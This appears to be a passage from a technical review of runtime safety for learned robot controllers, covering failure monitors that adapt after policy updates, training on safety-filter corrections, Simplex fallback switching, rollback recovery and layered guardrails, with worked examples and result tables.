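Jadhav and colleagues tested SFF on five suites of simulated tasks. Each series began with 200 runs under normal conditions. Every 60 runs after that, the conditions changed without notice, for example through dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera or worn gripper fingers. The table gives the AUROC from the 21st run onward after each change, calculated by comparing only runs of the same task. The last column is for a monitor that retrains on recent runs whenever a statistical test detects a change.

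| Suite | Frozen monitor | SFF | Reset on detected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 0.707 | 0.736 | 0.656 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.698 | 0.748 | 0.672 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.759 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, new starting conditions | 0.719 | 0.752 | 0.671 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, another version of the policy | 0.663 | 0.656 | 0.632 |

SFF ranked failures better than the frozen monitor on four of the five suites, but only by 0.02 to 0.05. A novelty score that uses no post-deployment outcomes did better than SFF on LIBERO-Goal, reaching 0.805, but it reached only 0.663 on LIBERO-10.

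SFF's overall false-alarm rate stayed between 8.2% and 8.9%. When the light and the objects changed together, it rose to between 19% and 37%. Part of this rise is probably due to the many failures in these periods, because the threshold can move only after a success. In one suite, 77% of the runs in these periods failed, leaving about 14 successes in a block of 60.

The policy stayed the same within each of these series, so the results show how SFF performs when the environment changes. They are only indirect evidence of how it would perform after the policy's weights are updated.

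### Recorded runs from real arms

The evidence on changing policies comes from 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real SO-101 arms. Jadhav and colleagues replayed each recording through the network that had controlled the arm to recover its internal activity at every policy call. They fitted each monitor to ten runs of one task and used five more to set its threshold. They then tested it on the remaining runs of that task, followed without warning by runs of another. For one VLA, two of the switches changed the version of the policy but kept the same task.

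The table shows the AUROC after the switch. A full reset is given the time of the switch and refits the monitor on runs of the new task. Periodic retraining refits the monitor on all past runs every 20 runs.

| VLA | Runs | Frozen | Full reset | Periodic retraining | SFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 75 | 0.492 | 0.623 | 0.627 | 0.656 |
| π0.5 | 120 | 0.552 | 0.597 | 0.613 | 0.616 |
| π0 | 149 | 0.581 | 0.626 | 0.624 | 0.688 |
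| MolmoAct 2 | 90 | 0.517 | 0.605 | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| Average | | 0.536 | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.656 |

Over the first ten runs after a switch, SFF and the frozen monitor were both barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, SFF had reached 0.71, while the frozen monitor was still near chance at 0.51. The first 20 runs would take 80 minutes on a robot with four-minute tasks. Wang and colleagues' training session lasted four hours, so a policy that changes on that timescale may not stay the same long enough for one arm's monitor to catch up. Pooling outcomes across the fleet would help. Gradual updates might also do less damage than an abrupt switch, but the recordings contain only abrupt switches.

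An operator usually knows when a robot gets a new task or new weights, so the full reset is a fairer comparison than the frozen monitor. SFF's advantage over the full reset was 0.044 (95% interval 0.018 to 0.068). Jadhav and colleagues planned this comparison only after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with the frozen monitor.

Before the switch, SFF performed worse than the frozen monitor, with an average AUROC of 0.56 compared with 0.62, probably because the few extra outcomes it learned from added more noise than information. The effect of the switch on the frozen monitor varied by VLA. With π0.5, its AUROC fell from 0.723 to 0.552, which accounts for about half of the average drop across the four VLAs. With π0, it barely changed, from 0.582 to 0.581, so there SFF improved on a monitor that was already weak before the switch.

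The task and the weights changed together in nearly all of the switches, so the recordings don't isolate the damage done by new weights. They also provide no evidence about false alarms on real robots. A conformal threshold with a 10% target needs at least nine successful runs, and five calibration runs allowed only a 50% target. Jadhav and colleagues have not yet run SFF on a live arm.

### Runs that the monitor stops

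In all of these tests, the monitor did not intervene, so every run reached its natural end. In deployment, an alarm may stop the arm. The monitor then gets no data on whether the run would have succeeded, which is needed to determine whether the alarm was false.

This would break the threshold rule. Suppose τ is 0.70 and the robot stops at every alarm. Successes are then observed only in runs without an alarm, and each one lowers τ by 0.005. After 40 of them, τ is 0.50. Runs that would have peaked at 0.6 and succeeded now stop early, and none of them counts as a false alarm. The threshold keeps falling until the robot stops in almost every run.

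One remedy is to let a random half of the alarmed runs continue and count each of their outcomes twice. A false alarm then raises τ by 0.09 instead of 0.045 but is observed only half as often, so the average change in τ stays the same. Jadhav and colleagues simulated such random stops, with and without double counting, and the AUROC changed by between −0.019 and +0.006. However, they withheld the outcomes only from the last layer, and the threshold still used all of them, so the downward spiral remains untested. Letting alarmed runs continue is also acceptable only where failure does little harm, which may be true of a missed grasp but not of an arm swinging toward someone's face.

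An operator could instead judge whether each stopped run would have succeeded, but some of those judgements would be wrong. When Jadhav and colleagues reversed a fifth of the outcomes at random, the AUROC fell by 0.006 to 0.038 in simulation and by 0.036 on the real recordings. Losing half the outcomes had little effect in most simulated suites but lowered the AUROC by 0.060 on the real recordings, which contain far fewer runs.

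Human help distorts the labels in another way. Wang and colleagues let an operator take over when a run goes wrong, and they label the whole run by its final result, so a run that a person rescued can count as a success. A monitor trained on the same labels would treat the mistakes before the rescue as harmless, and better operators would produce more such examples.

### Policies trained on a filter's corrections

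A safety filter changes individual commands but not the policy, so the policy may output the same bad motion at every step. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the filter's corrections as training data in *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their method, FailBank, runs the policy in simulation while a barrier-function filter with exact knowledge of the scene records the corrections it would make but doesn't apply them. FailBank keeps the corrections that look useful based on what happened next in the run. It also keeps successful actions that needed no correction, to preserve what the policy already did well. It then trains a small set of additional weights on both.

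The trained policy runs without the filter. The table shows averages over ten simulated tasks with stationary obstacles. Cost measures unwanted contact caused by the policy. AEGIS is the camera-based filter that guards only the gripper.

| Method | π0.5 success | π0.5 cost | π0 success | π0 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 66.0% | 47.8 | 47.5% | 10.6 |
| Policy with AEGIS | 49.1% | 29.0 | 44.9% | 6.3 |
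| FailBank, no filter | 74.5% | 30.8 | 54.4% | 8.1 |

FailBank succeeded more often than AEGIS but made slightly more contact with obstacles. Part of the difference may come from perception, since AEGIS had to find the obstacles by camera while FailBank learned from a filter that knew their exact positions. FailBank's rate of contact is also still far from zero, and its learned obstacle avoidance has no mathematical guarantee.

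A filter that is active while engineers collect data changes which failures a monitor learns to recognise. Cui and colleagues ran one task from 46 starting points, with and without the filter's corrections. The policy succeeded in 40 runs without the filter and 37 with it, because the filter prevented five failures but caused eight new ones. A monitor trained on the nine failures in the filtered data would therefore mostly learn to recognise a blocked arm, which would be of little use once the policy had learned to go around the obstacle.

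FailBank avoids this by letting the policy's own commands run. That is harmless in a simulator, but on a real counter the arm would break the glass that the filter could have saved. A compromise is to keep the filter active and log the policy's original commands. The log would show where the filter changed a command, but not how the run would have ended without the change.

Training on corrections can also remove a warning sign. Frequent corrections are worth monitoring because they mean the policy keeps heading for an obstacle. After training, corrections should become rarer, even if the policy still fails for other reasons, such as reaching for the wrong object. An alarm threshold based on the old number of corrections would then miss more failures.

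Before accepting an update, FailBank checks that the new policy's prediction error on held-out data has not grown too much and that its first action in each chunk stays close to the original policy's. These checks limit how far the behaviour can move, but they don't test whether a monitor still works. Replaying old recordings through the new network would show whether its internal features have shifted, but not whether the monitor's score still predicts failure, because the old policy produced the outcomes in those recordings. Engineers need new runs to test this, perhaps in a Simplex arrangement, where a trusted controller can take over from the new policy.

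A monitor would need to be checked again after every policy update. Over five rounds of FailBank on one task, the success rate peaked in the second round and contact was lowest in the third, after which both fluctuated. The policy from each round was better than the original, but a monitor checked only after the second round would have been used on three later versions of the policy without being rechecked.

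### Constraints that survive an update

The barrier condition for the glass limits the gripper's speed to twice its remaining margin. This condition depends only on distance and speed, so it remains valid when the policy's weights change. The same is true of a torque limit or a momentum observer that detects contact from joint measurements.

Some filters for VLAs lack this independence. KNOWS, for instance, finds the target object through one attention head inside π0.5. Retraining could change what that head responds to, and the filter might then treat the glass as the target and stop protecting it. After each update, engineers would have to check that the head still picks out the right object. A filter that gets the target from a separate detector does not need this check.

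Even a constraint on the robot's state can have settings that depend on the policy. With the speed limit from the glass example, checking once per action chunk is enough only if chunks last half a second or less. If an updated policy issues one-second chunks, a gripper 20 cm from the glass may still approach at 0.30 m/s and reach it after 0.67 seconds, before the next check. The formula is still correct, but the filter must run at least twice per chunk or use a lower limit.

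A new task can invalidate a constraint. If the instruction changes to "pick up the glass", a rule that keeps the gripper 5 cm from the glass makes the task impossible. A heavier object changes the torques that a momentum observer should expect. Constraints on the robot's state are therefore more likely to remain valid after an update to the policy's weights than after a change in its instructions.

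A constraint that still holds after an update can interfere more with the task than it did before. Wang and colleagues reward a run with 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and they acknowledge that their training does not explicitly model safety. That reward does not discourage a shorter path that passes close to the glass. An update could therefore raise the policy's success rate without the filter but lower it with the filter on, because the filter would intervene more often. Engineers should measure the success rate of a new version with the filter on.

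## What happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the robot can still respond safely, such as by stopping, backing up, or handing control to a simpler controller. Engineers have to choose the response in advance, and the right choice depends on how fast the robot is moving and what it is holding.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, normally runs the robot, with a simple trusted controller as a backup. A switching rule tracks the robot's state and switches to the backup while the backup can still recover.

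A recovery controller's region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which it brings the robot to a chosen resting state. The robot could still hit a wall on the way, so engineers keep only the starting states from which the whole recovery is safe.

The switch to a trusted controller must happen while the robot still has room to stop. Or's warehouse robot needs 0.95 m to stop from 1.2 m/s, including a 0.2 m safety margin. Without the margin, a trusted controller that simply brakes needs at least 0.75 m of clear floor at that speed and 2.4 m at 2.4 m/s. A rule that waited until the robot was 20 cm from a pallet would act too late to prevent a collision, because at 1.2 m/s the robot travels 30 cm before its brakes act.

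Even a threshold of 0.75 m is too short if the rule runs only ten times a second. Suppose the pallet is 0.80 m away at one check, so the policy keeps control. By the next check, only 0.68 m remains, and a robot that starts to react then will hit the pallet at about 0.5 m/s. The rule therefore has to test the state that the robot will reach by the next check. If the policy could also accelerate at 1 m/s² between checks, the switch has to happen at 0.98 m.

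### Trying out new versions

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) notes that engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems, and also used it to update controllers on running systems. This makes it attractive for a policy that changes after deployment, because a rule based on braking distance still applies after an update. Engineers can also count takeovers to see whether a new version leads the robot into unsafe situations more often than the old one.

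Simplex protects only against the hazards its rule covers. For example, a new policy that fetches the wrong pallet would not trigger a rule about braking distance. Engineers also have to recalculate the rule if the robot carries a heavier load or the new policy can accelerate harder than they assumed.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues built two Simplex systems around neural networks. In one, a small network balances a rod upright at the end of a motor-driven arm. The software computes an instability index, xᵀPx, where x holds the angles of the arm and rod and their rates of change, and the matrix P defines an ellipsoid inside the trusted controller's region of attraction. When the index reaches 1, at the ellipsoid's surface, the trusted controller takes over. It returns control to the network once the index falls below 0.1.

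In one test, a push drove the network toward instability, and the trusted controller brought the rod back. The software also switches to the trusted controller if the network's command arrives late, which matters because the slowest round trip took 3.98 ms of a 4 ms control period.

This system tests the current state rather than the predicted one. Nesti and colleagues accept this shortcut because the ellipsoid is smaller than the true region. They simulated many states on its surface while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The trusted controller recovered from every sampled state, which supports the rule but does not prove it.

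The second system is a rover that drives down a corridor using distances from a LiDAR, a laser scanner. As an obstacle gets closer, the trusted software limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the software triggered a stop within one 100 ms scanning period. In another test, a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. The speed limits took effect several times, and the rover finished the course without an emergency stop. The tests show that both systems can recover, but they don't give a failure rate for either.

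### The cost of a cautious fallback

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated delivery robot that has to stay within 1 m of its path. Its trusted controller steers toward a point 1 m ahead and drives at up to 0.5 m/s. Jäger and colleagues estimated the region of attraction from about 1.19 million simulations, one for each of 11,907 starting states on each of 100 random paths. They then tested two versions of a learned controller, one of which they had deliberately stopped training early, with the same fallback and switching rule. The table gives the results of 30 runs per controller on a square-cornered track.

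| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted controller alone | 0.54 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Fully trained network alone | 1.38 m | 0.73 m/s |
| Fully trained network with Simplex | 0.71 m | 0.49 m/s |
| Undertrained network alone | 2.75 m | 0.81 m/s |
| Undertrained network with Simplex | 0.94 m | 0.50 m/s |

Simplex kept both networks within the limit, which is encouraging for a policy that changes. But the trusted controller alone was about as fast and stayed closer to the path, so the learned controller added nothing useful on this track. After each switch, the trusted controller keeps control for at least 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in the simulations. At 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in that time, most of a straight section between two corners. On a gently curving track, the fully trained network with Simplex was about 9% faster than the trusted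 controller and strayed no further from the path.

The region of attraction also underestimated the largest deviation during recovery. It predicted 0.68 m, but the undertrained network with Simplex reached 0.94 m. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp corners that their simulations had not covered. The robot stayed within 1 m only because the rule left some margin.

### Several fallback controllers

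A robot with several trusted controllers can leave its learned controller in charge for longer, because only one of the trusted controllers has to be able to recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses two trusted controllers. One drives at 1 m/s and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 m/s and usually recovers faster. For each controller, the software calculates in advance which states are recoverable on bends of different sharpness. During a run, it looks up the bends ahead and keeps only the states that are recoverable on all of them. This takes 0.028 ms on average, although the advance calculation takes about 100 minutes per controller.

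In simulations that matched the software's model, the robot stayed within 1 m of its path in all 4,000 runs, even though a fault reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The gain from a second fallback was small. With both available, the robot could drift an average of 0.44 m from its path before the software took over, compared with 0.41 m with one fallback alone and 0.39 m with the other.

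Tests on a real robot exposed a larger problem. The software predicts where the main controller's command will take the robot and switches to a fallback if no fallback could recover from there. The table shows the largest deviation on circular paths for different prediction times.

| Prediction time | With one fallback | With two fallbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
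| 0.50 s | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

Predicting one control step (0.05 s) ahead was enough in the matched simulations but not on the real robot, probably because the model leaves out wheel slip and assumes the motors respond instantly. When the prediction covered 0.50 s, the robot with two fallbacks broke the 1 m limit in three of 43 interventions, all when the software switched directly to the faster fallback.

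With the prediction time set to 0.60 s, the robot then drove an urban route three times under the control of a neural network trained on human driving. It stayed within 0.41 m of its path and needed about one brief intervention per run. The guarantee for the real robot therefore depends on a prediction time that the engineers found by testing, and a faster policy or slippery pavement could require a longer one.

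### Rapid switching

If the same threshold triggers both the takeover and the return, control can switch rapidly between the network and the trusted controller. Suppose the pendulum's software used an index of 1 for both. The network might push the index from 0.99 to 1.01 in one step, the trusted controller might bring it back to 0.99 in the next, and control would switch 250 times a second. This chattering makes the motion jerky, wears out motors and can destabilise the robot.

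Nesti and colleagues limit chattering by setting the return threshold at 0.1, well below the takeover threshold. The index grows with the square of the distance from balance, so in any given direction the rod must come back to about a third of its distance at takeover before control returns. The 12.45-second minimum in the path-following system has the same purpose. The design with two fallbacks limits switching without a fixed minimum. During a recovery, its software can switch only to a controller with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so the number of switches is finite.

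These measures don't stop a slower cycle in which the trusted controller recovers, the policy gets control back and then makes the same mistake again. A limit on the number of takeovers per task would break this cycle, and the robot could ask for help once it reaches the limit.

### Rolling a VLA back

A region of attraction is hard to calculate for an arm controlled by a VLA. The arm's own motion is easy enough to model, but whether it can recover also depends on its grip and on the objects involved, such as a mug or a glass. *SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead returns the arm to an earlier position that seemed safe and lets the VLA try again.

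SafeLoop uses a vision-language model to predict whether a hazard is coming and how soon. It makes separate predictions for the robot's body, such as a collision or a jammed arm, and for objects, such as a drop or a knocked-over glass. About once a second, a small network reads these predictions and chooses whether to continue, save the current joint positions or roll back. To roll back, the software picks the saved position with the lowest predicted risk and plans a collision-free path to it. The VLA then receives a new image, and its next attempt may differ because its choice of motion is partly random.

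Lou and colleagues ran each method 384 times on 24 simulated tasks. The table shows the results for the VLA π0. SAFE is the failure detector that reads a VLA's internal features.

| Response | Task success | Runs with a body hazard | Runs with an object hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New action, no rollback | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SAFE alarm, then stop | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% |
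| SAFE alarm, then backtrack | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Moving back clearly helps, because a new action often can't free an arm that is already jammed. SafeLoop's advantage over SAFE with backtracking is smaller. It had about 12 fewer runs with an object hazard but three more with a body hazard. The comparison may favour SafeLoop, because its rollbacks did not count toward the step limit, while SAFE with backtracking sometimes used up its steps.

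When the robot stopped at every hazard that SafeLoop predicted, almost no run succeeded. Without any intervention, π0 succeeds in 59% of runs, so SafeLoop must raise a false alarm in nearly every run that would have gone well. Rollback makes these false alarms tolerable because each one causes a short detour instead of ending the task.

On real robot arms, SafeLoop cut hazards by about 78%, and success rates stayed about the same. The tests covered folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer, with 25 runs of each task. Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the predictor on labelled real images but did not retrain the network that chooses the response.

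Rollback returns the arm to an earlier position, but it can't undo damage such as a broken glass. The saved position may also be unsafe, because the predictor may have been wrong to rate it as low-risk, or a person may have moved into the way since. At one decision per second, a hand moving at 0.3 m/s can travel 30 cm between decisions.

The method also depends on the VLA behaving differently on the next attempt. If the VLA has an 80% chance of repeating a mistake, three independent attempts all fail 51% of the time. If an update makes its behaviour more consistent and raises that chance to 95%, all three fail 86% of the time.

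### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good response for a slow arm with an empty gripper, but a sudden stop can be dangerous when the arm is carrying a full kettle of hot water. If the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s when a hand appears in its path, braking at 5 m/s² stops it within 2.5 cm but tilts the water's surface by 27°. Sloshing can tilt the surface further, so the kettle may spill onto the hand. Braking at 1 m/s² tilts the surface by only 6° but takes 12.5 cm, so it is safer only if the alarm comes early enough to leave that much room.

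If an alarm goes off while a robot arm is pouring from a kettle, freezing the arm's joints keeps the spout tilted. At 50 ml per second, a 250 ml cup overflows after five seconds. A better fallback turns the kettle upright, puts it down and then stops. Returning the arm to an earlier position might also help, but a collision-free path doesn't necessarily keep the kettle level. If a stop cuts the power, some grippers may drop the kettle.

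Kim and colleagues describe a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. They would instead have it slow down, increase its clearance from 0.3 m to 1.0 m and put the pan down farther away, stopping only if it cannot keep that clearance.

A legged robot in mid-step may be unable to stop at all. In a standard simplified model, the robot's mass is a single point at constant height above the foot. To come to rest, the robot needs to support itself at a point ahead of its centre of mass, at a distance of

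speed × √(height / gravity)

For a humanoid moving at 0.5 m/s with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the ground, this distance is 0.5 × √(0.9/9.81) = 0.15 m. If its centre of mass is directly above the ankle and its foot reaches 12 cm forward, the robot cannot stop on that foot and will fall if it freezes with the other leg in the air. It has to finish the step and place the other foot at least 15 cm ahead. If it delays the step by half a second, the distance grows to 28 cm, even if it shifts its weight to its toes. The safe response is therefore another controlled movement, which has to happen quickly to work.

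Or's scheme lets the software approve a robot action only if an adequate fallback exists. The software would have to check before the pour that the arm has room to turn the kettle upright, and before each of the humanoid's steps that there is somewhere to put the other foot.

### Two layers and one camera

Engineers often add a second safety layer to catch faults that the first one misses. If each layer misses 10% of faults and the misses are independent, 1% of faults (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. But if all the misses come from a faulty camera that both layers use, both miss the same 10%, so the second layer catches no additional faults.

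Real systems probably lie in between. Suppose half of each layer's misses come from a camera fault that no layer can detect, and the other half are independent. The table shows the share of faults that all the layers miss.

| Number of layers | All misses independent | Half from the shared camera | All from the shared camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

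When two layers share half their misses, adding a third barely helps. Replacing the camera in one of the two layers would reduce their joint misses far more.

Programs that run separately can still fail together if they share a sensor. Nesti and colleagues run the rover's neural network and trusted software in isolated virtual machines on the same computer, which protects the trusted software if the network's operating system crashes or is attacked. But both parts use the same three distances from the same LiDAR, so if the scanner misses a glass door, neither part will react. SafeLoop's risk predictor and the VLA are also separate networks that use the same camera images.

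Learned layers can also have the same blind spots even when they use different sensors. Kim and colleagues say a safety layer should not share weights or training objectives with the policy, and should share as little training data as possible. They acknowledge that this is hard, because large models from different developers may have overlapping training data and similar designs.

Engineers can estimate the overlap by introducing faults and counting how often both layers miss the same one. This takes many trials. Two independent layers that each miss 10% of faults would both miss one fault in 100 on average, and a test with 20 faults could not reliably distinguish a joint miss rate of 1% from one of 5%.

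### The case for modular guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue in a position paper that robots built on large pretrained models need separate modules for monitoring and intervention. They start from the claim that homes and other open settings contain several kinds of hazard. A motion can exceed a physical limit, be wrong in context, or frighten a person who did not expect it. This seems right for a home robot, but a fenced factory robot that repeats one task may need only physical limits.

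The paper then claims that no single existing mechanism handles all of these hazards, because filters miss context and models that reason about context are too slow. This is a good reason to combine mechanisms today, but it doesn't show that a future system couldn't reason about context quickly enough. The word "necessary" in the paper's title is therefore stronger than this evidence supports.

Kim and colleagues argue that the rival approach, training the policy itself to be safe, improves typical behaviour but leaves nothing between a bad command and the motors when the policy fails. This is their most convincing point, and it fits FailBank's results, in which the trained policy still made contact with obstacles. However, it shows only that some safety layer should be outside the policy, and one large external safety model would also meet that requirement.

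Kim and colleagues argue against a single external model because hazards and human expectations change, while catastrophic failures are rare in training data. With separate modules, engineers can test and replace one without retraining the others. But modules that each pass their own tests can still work badly together. If three modules each independently reject 10% of good plans, the robot rejects about 27% of them. Kim and colleagues therefore want modules to coordinate how strict they are, for example by letting a plan go ahead when the command filter can maintain the required distance.

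Such coordination makes the monitor and the filter somewhat less independent. If the filter loosens its limits when the monitor reports low risk, a mistake by the monitor weakens both safeguards. Engineers could let the monitor tighten the limits but never loosen them below a fixed minimum, although the robot would then stop more often. Kim and colleagues illustrate their architecture with scenarios but do not measure its failure rate, so the size of this trade-off is unknown.

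### Hazards that depend on context

Putting a soft toy on a stove is harmless when the stove is cold and dangerous when it is hot. The arm's motion can be identical in both cases, so a distance rule cannot separate them. People may also deliberately give a robot harmful instructions. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment* that robots need layered, context-aware guardrails because people can trick them into unsafe actions.

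*RoboSafe* describes a guardrail for robots that use vision-language models to plan. The guardrail turns safety conditions into short pieces of code that it can check during a task. One part reviews recent actions and triggers a new plan if they break a condition that depends on time or order, such as not leaving a stove unattended after switching it on. Another part uses current observations and stored safety knowledge to predict which conditions the next action might break.

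In tests with several robot planners, *RoboSafe* reports 36.8% fewer risky events than leading alternatives, with almost no loss in task performance. It was also tested on real robot arms. The safety conditions are written as code, so an engineer can read them after an incident. But if the vision model mistakes a hot stove for a cold one, the check will approve placing a toy on it. A temperature sensor would provide independent evidence of whether the stove is hot.

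### A separate distance rule in a factory

Manufacturers can constrain a learned controller with an older kind of protection called speed-and-separation monitoring. A separate sensor, such as a safety-rated laser scanner, measures the distance between the robot and the nearest person. The robot has to slow down or stop early enough that the person cannot reach it while it is still moving.

Suppose a worker walks toward a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves toward the worker at 1 m/s. The system needs 0.1 s to react, and the arm needs another 0.3 s to stop. In those 0.4 s, the worker covers 0.64 m. The arm covers 0.10 m before it starts to brake and 0.15 m while braking. With a margin of 0.2 m, the minimum distance is

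0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m

The same calculation gives 0.69 m at half the speed and half the braking time, so a slower arm can work closer to people.

Like other distance constraints, this rule still applies after the learned controller's weights are updated. It also uses evidence from the scanner, which is separate from the controller's cameras. However, the arm can take longer to stop when it carries a heavier part, and the minimum distance must then increase. The rule also requires the same distance whether a metal part is cold or dripping hot oil, so the manufacturer needs a further check for hazards that depend on what the arm is carrying.
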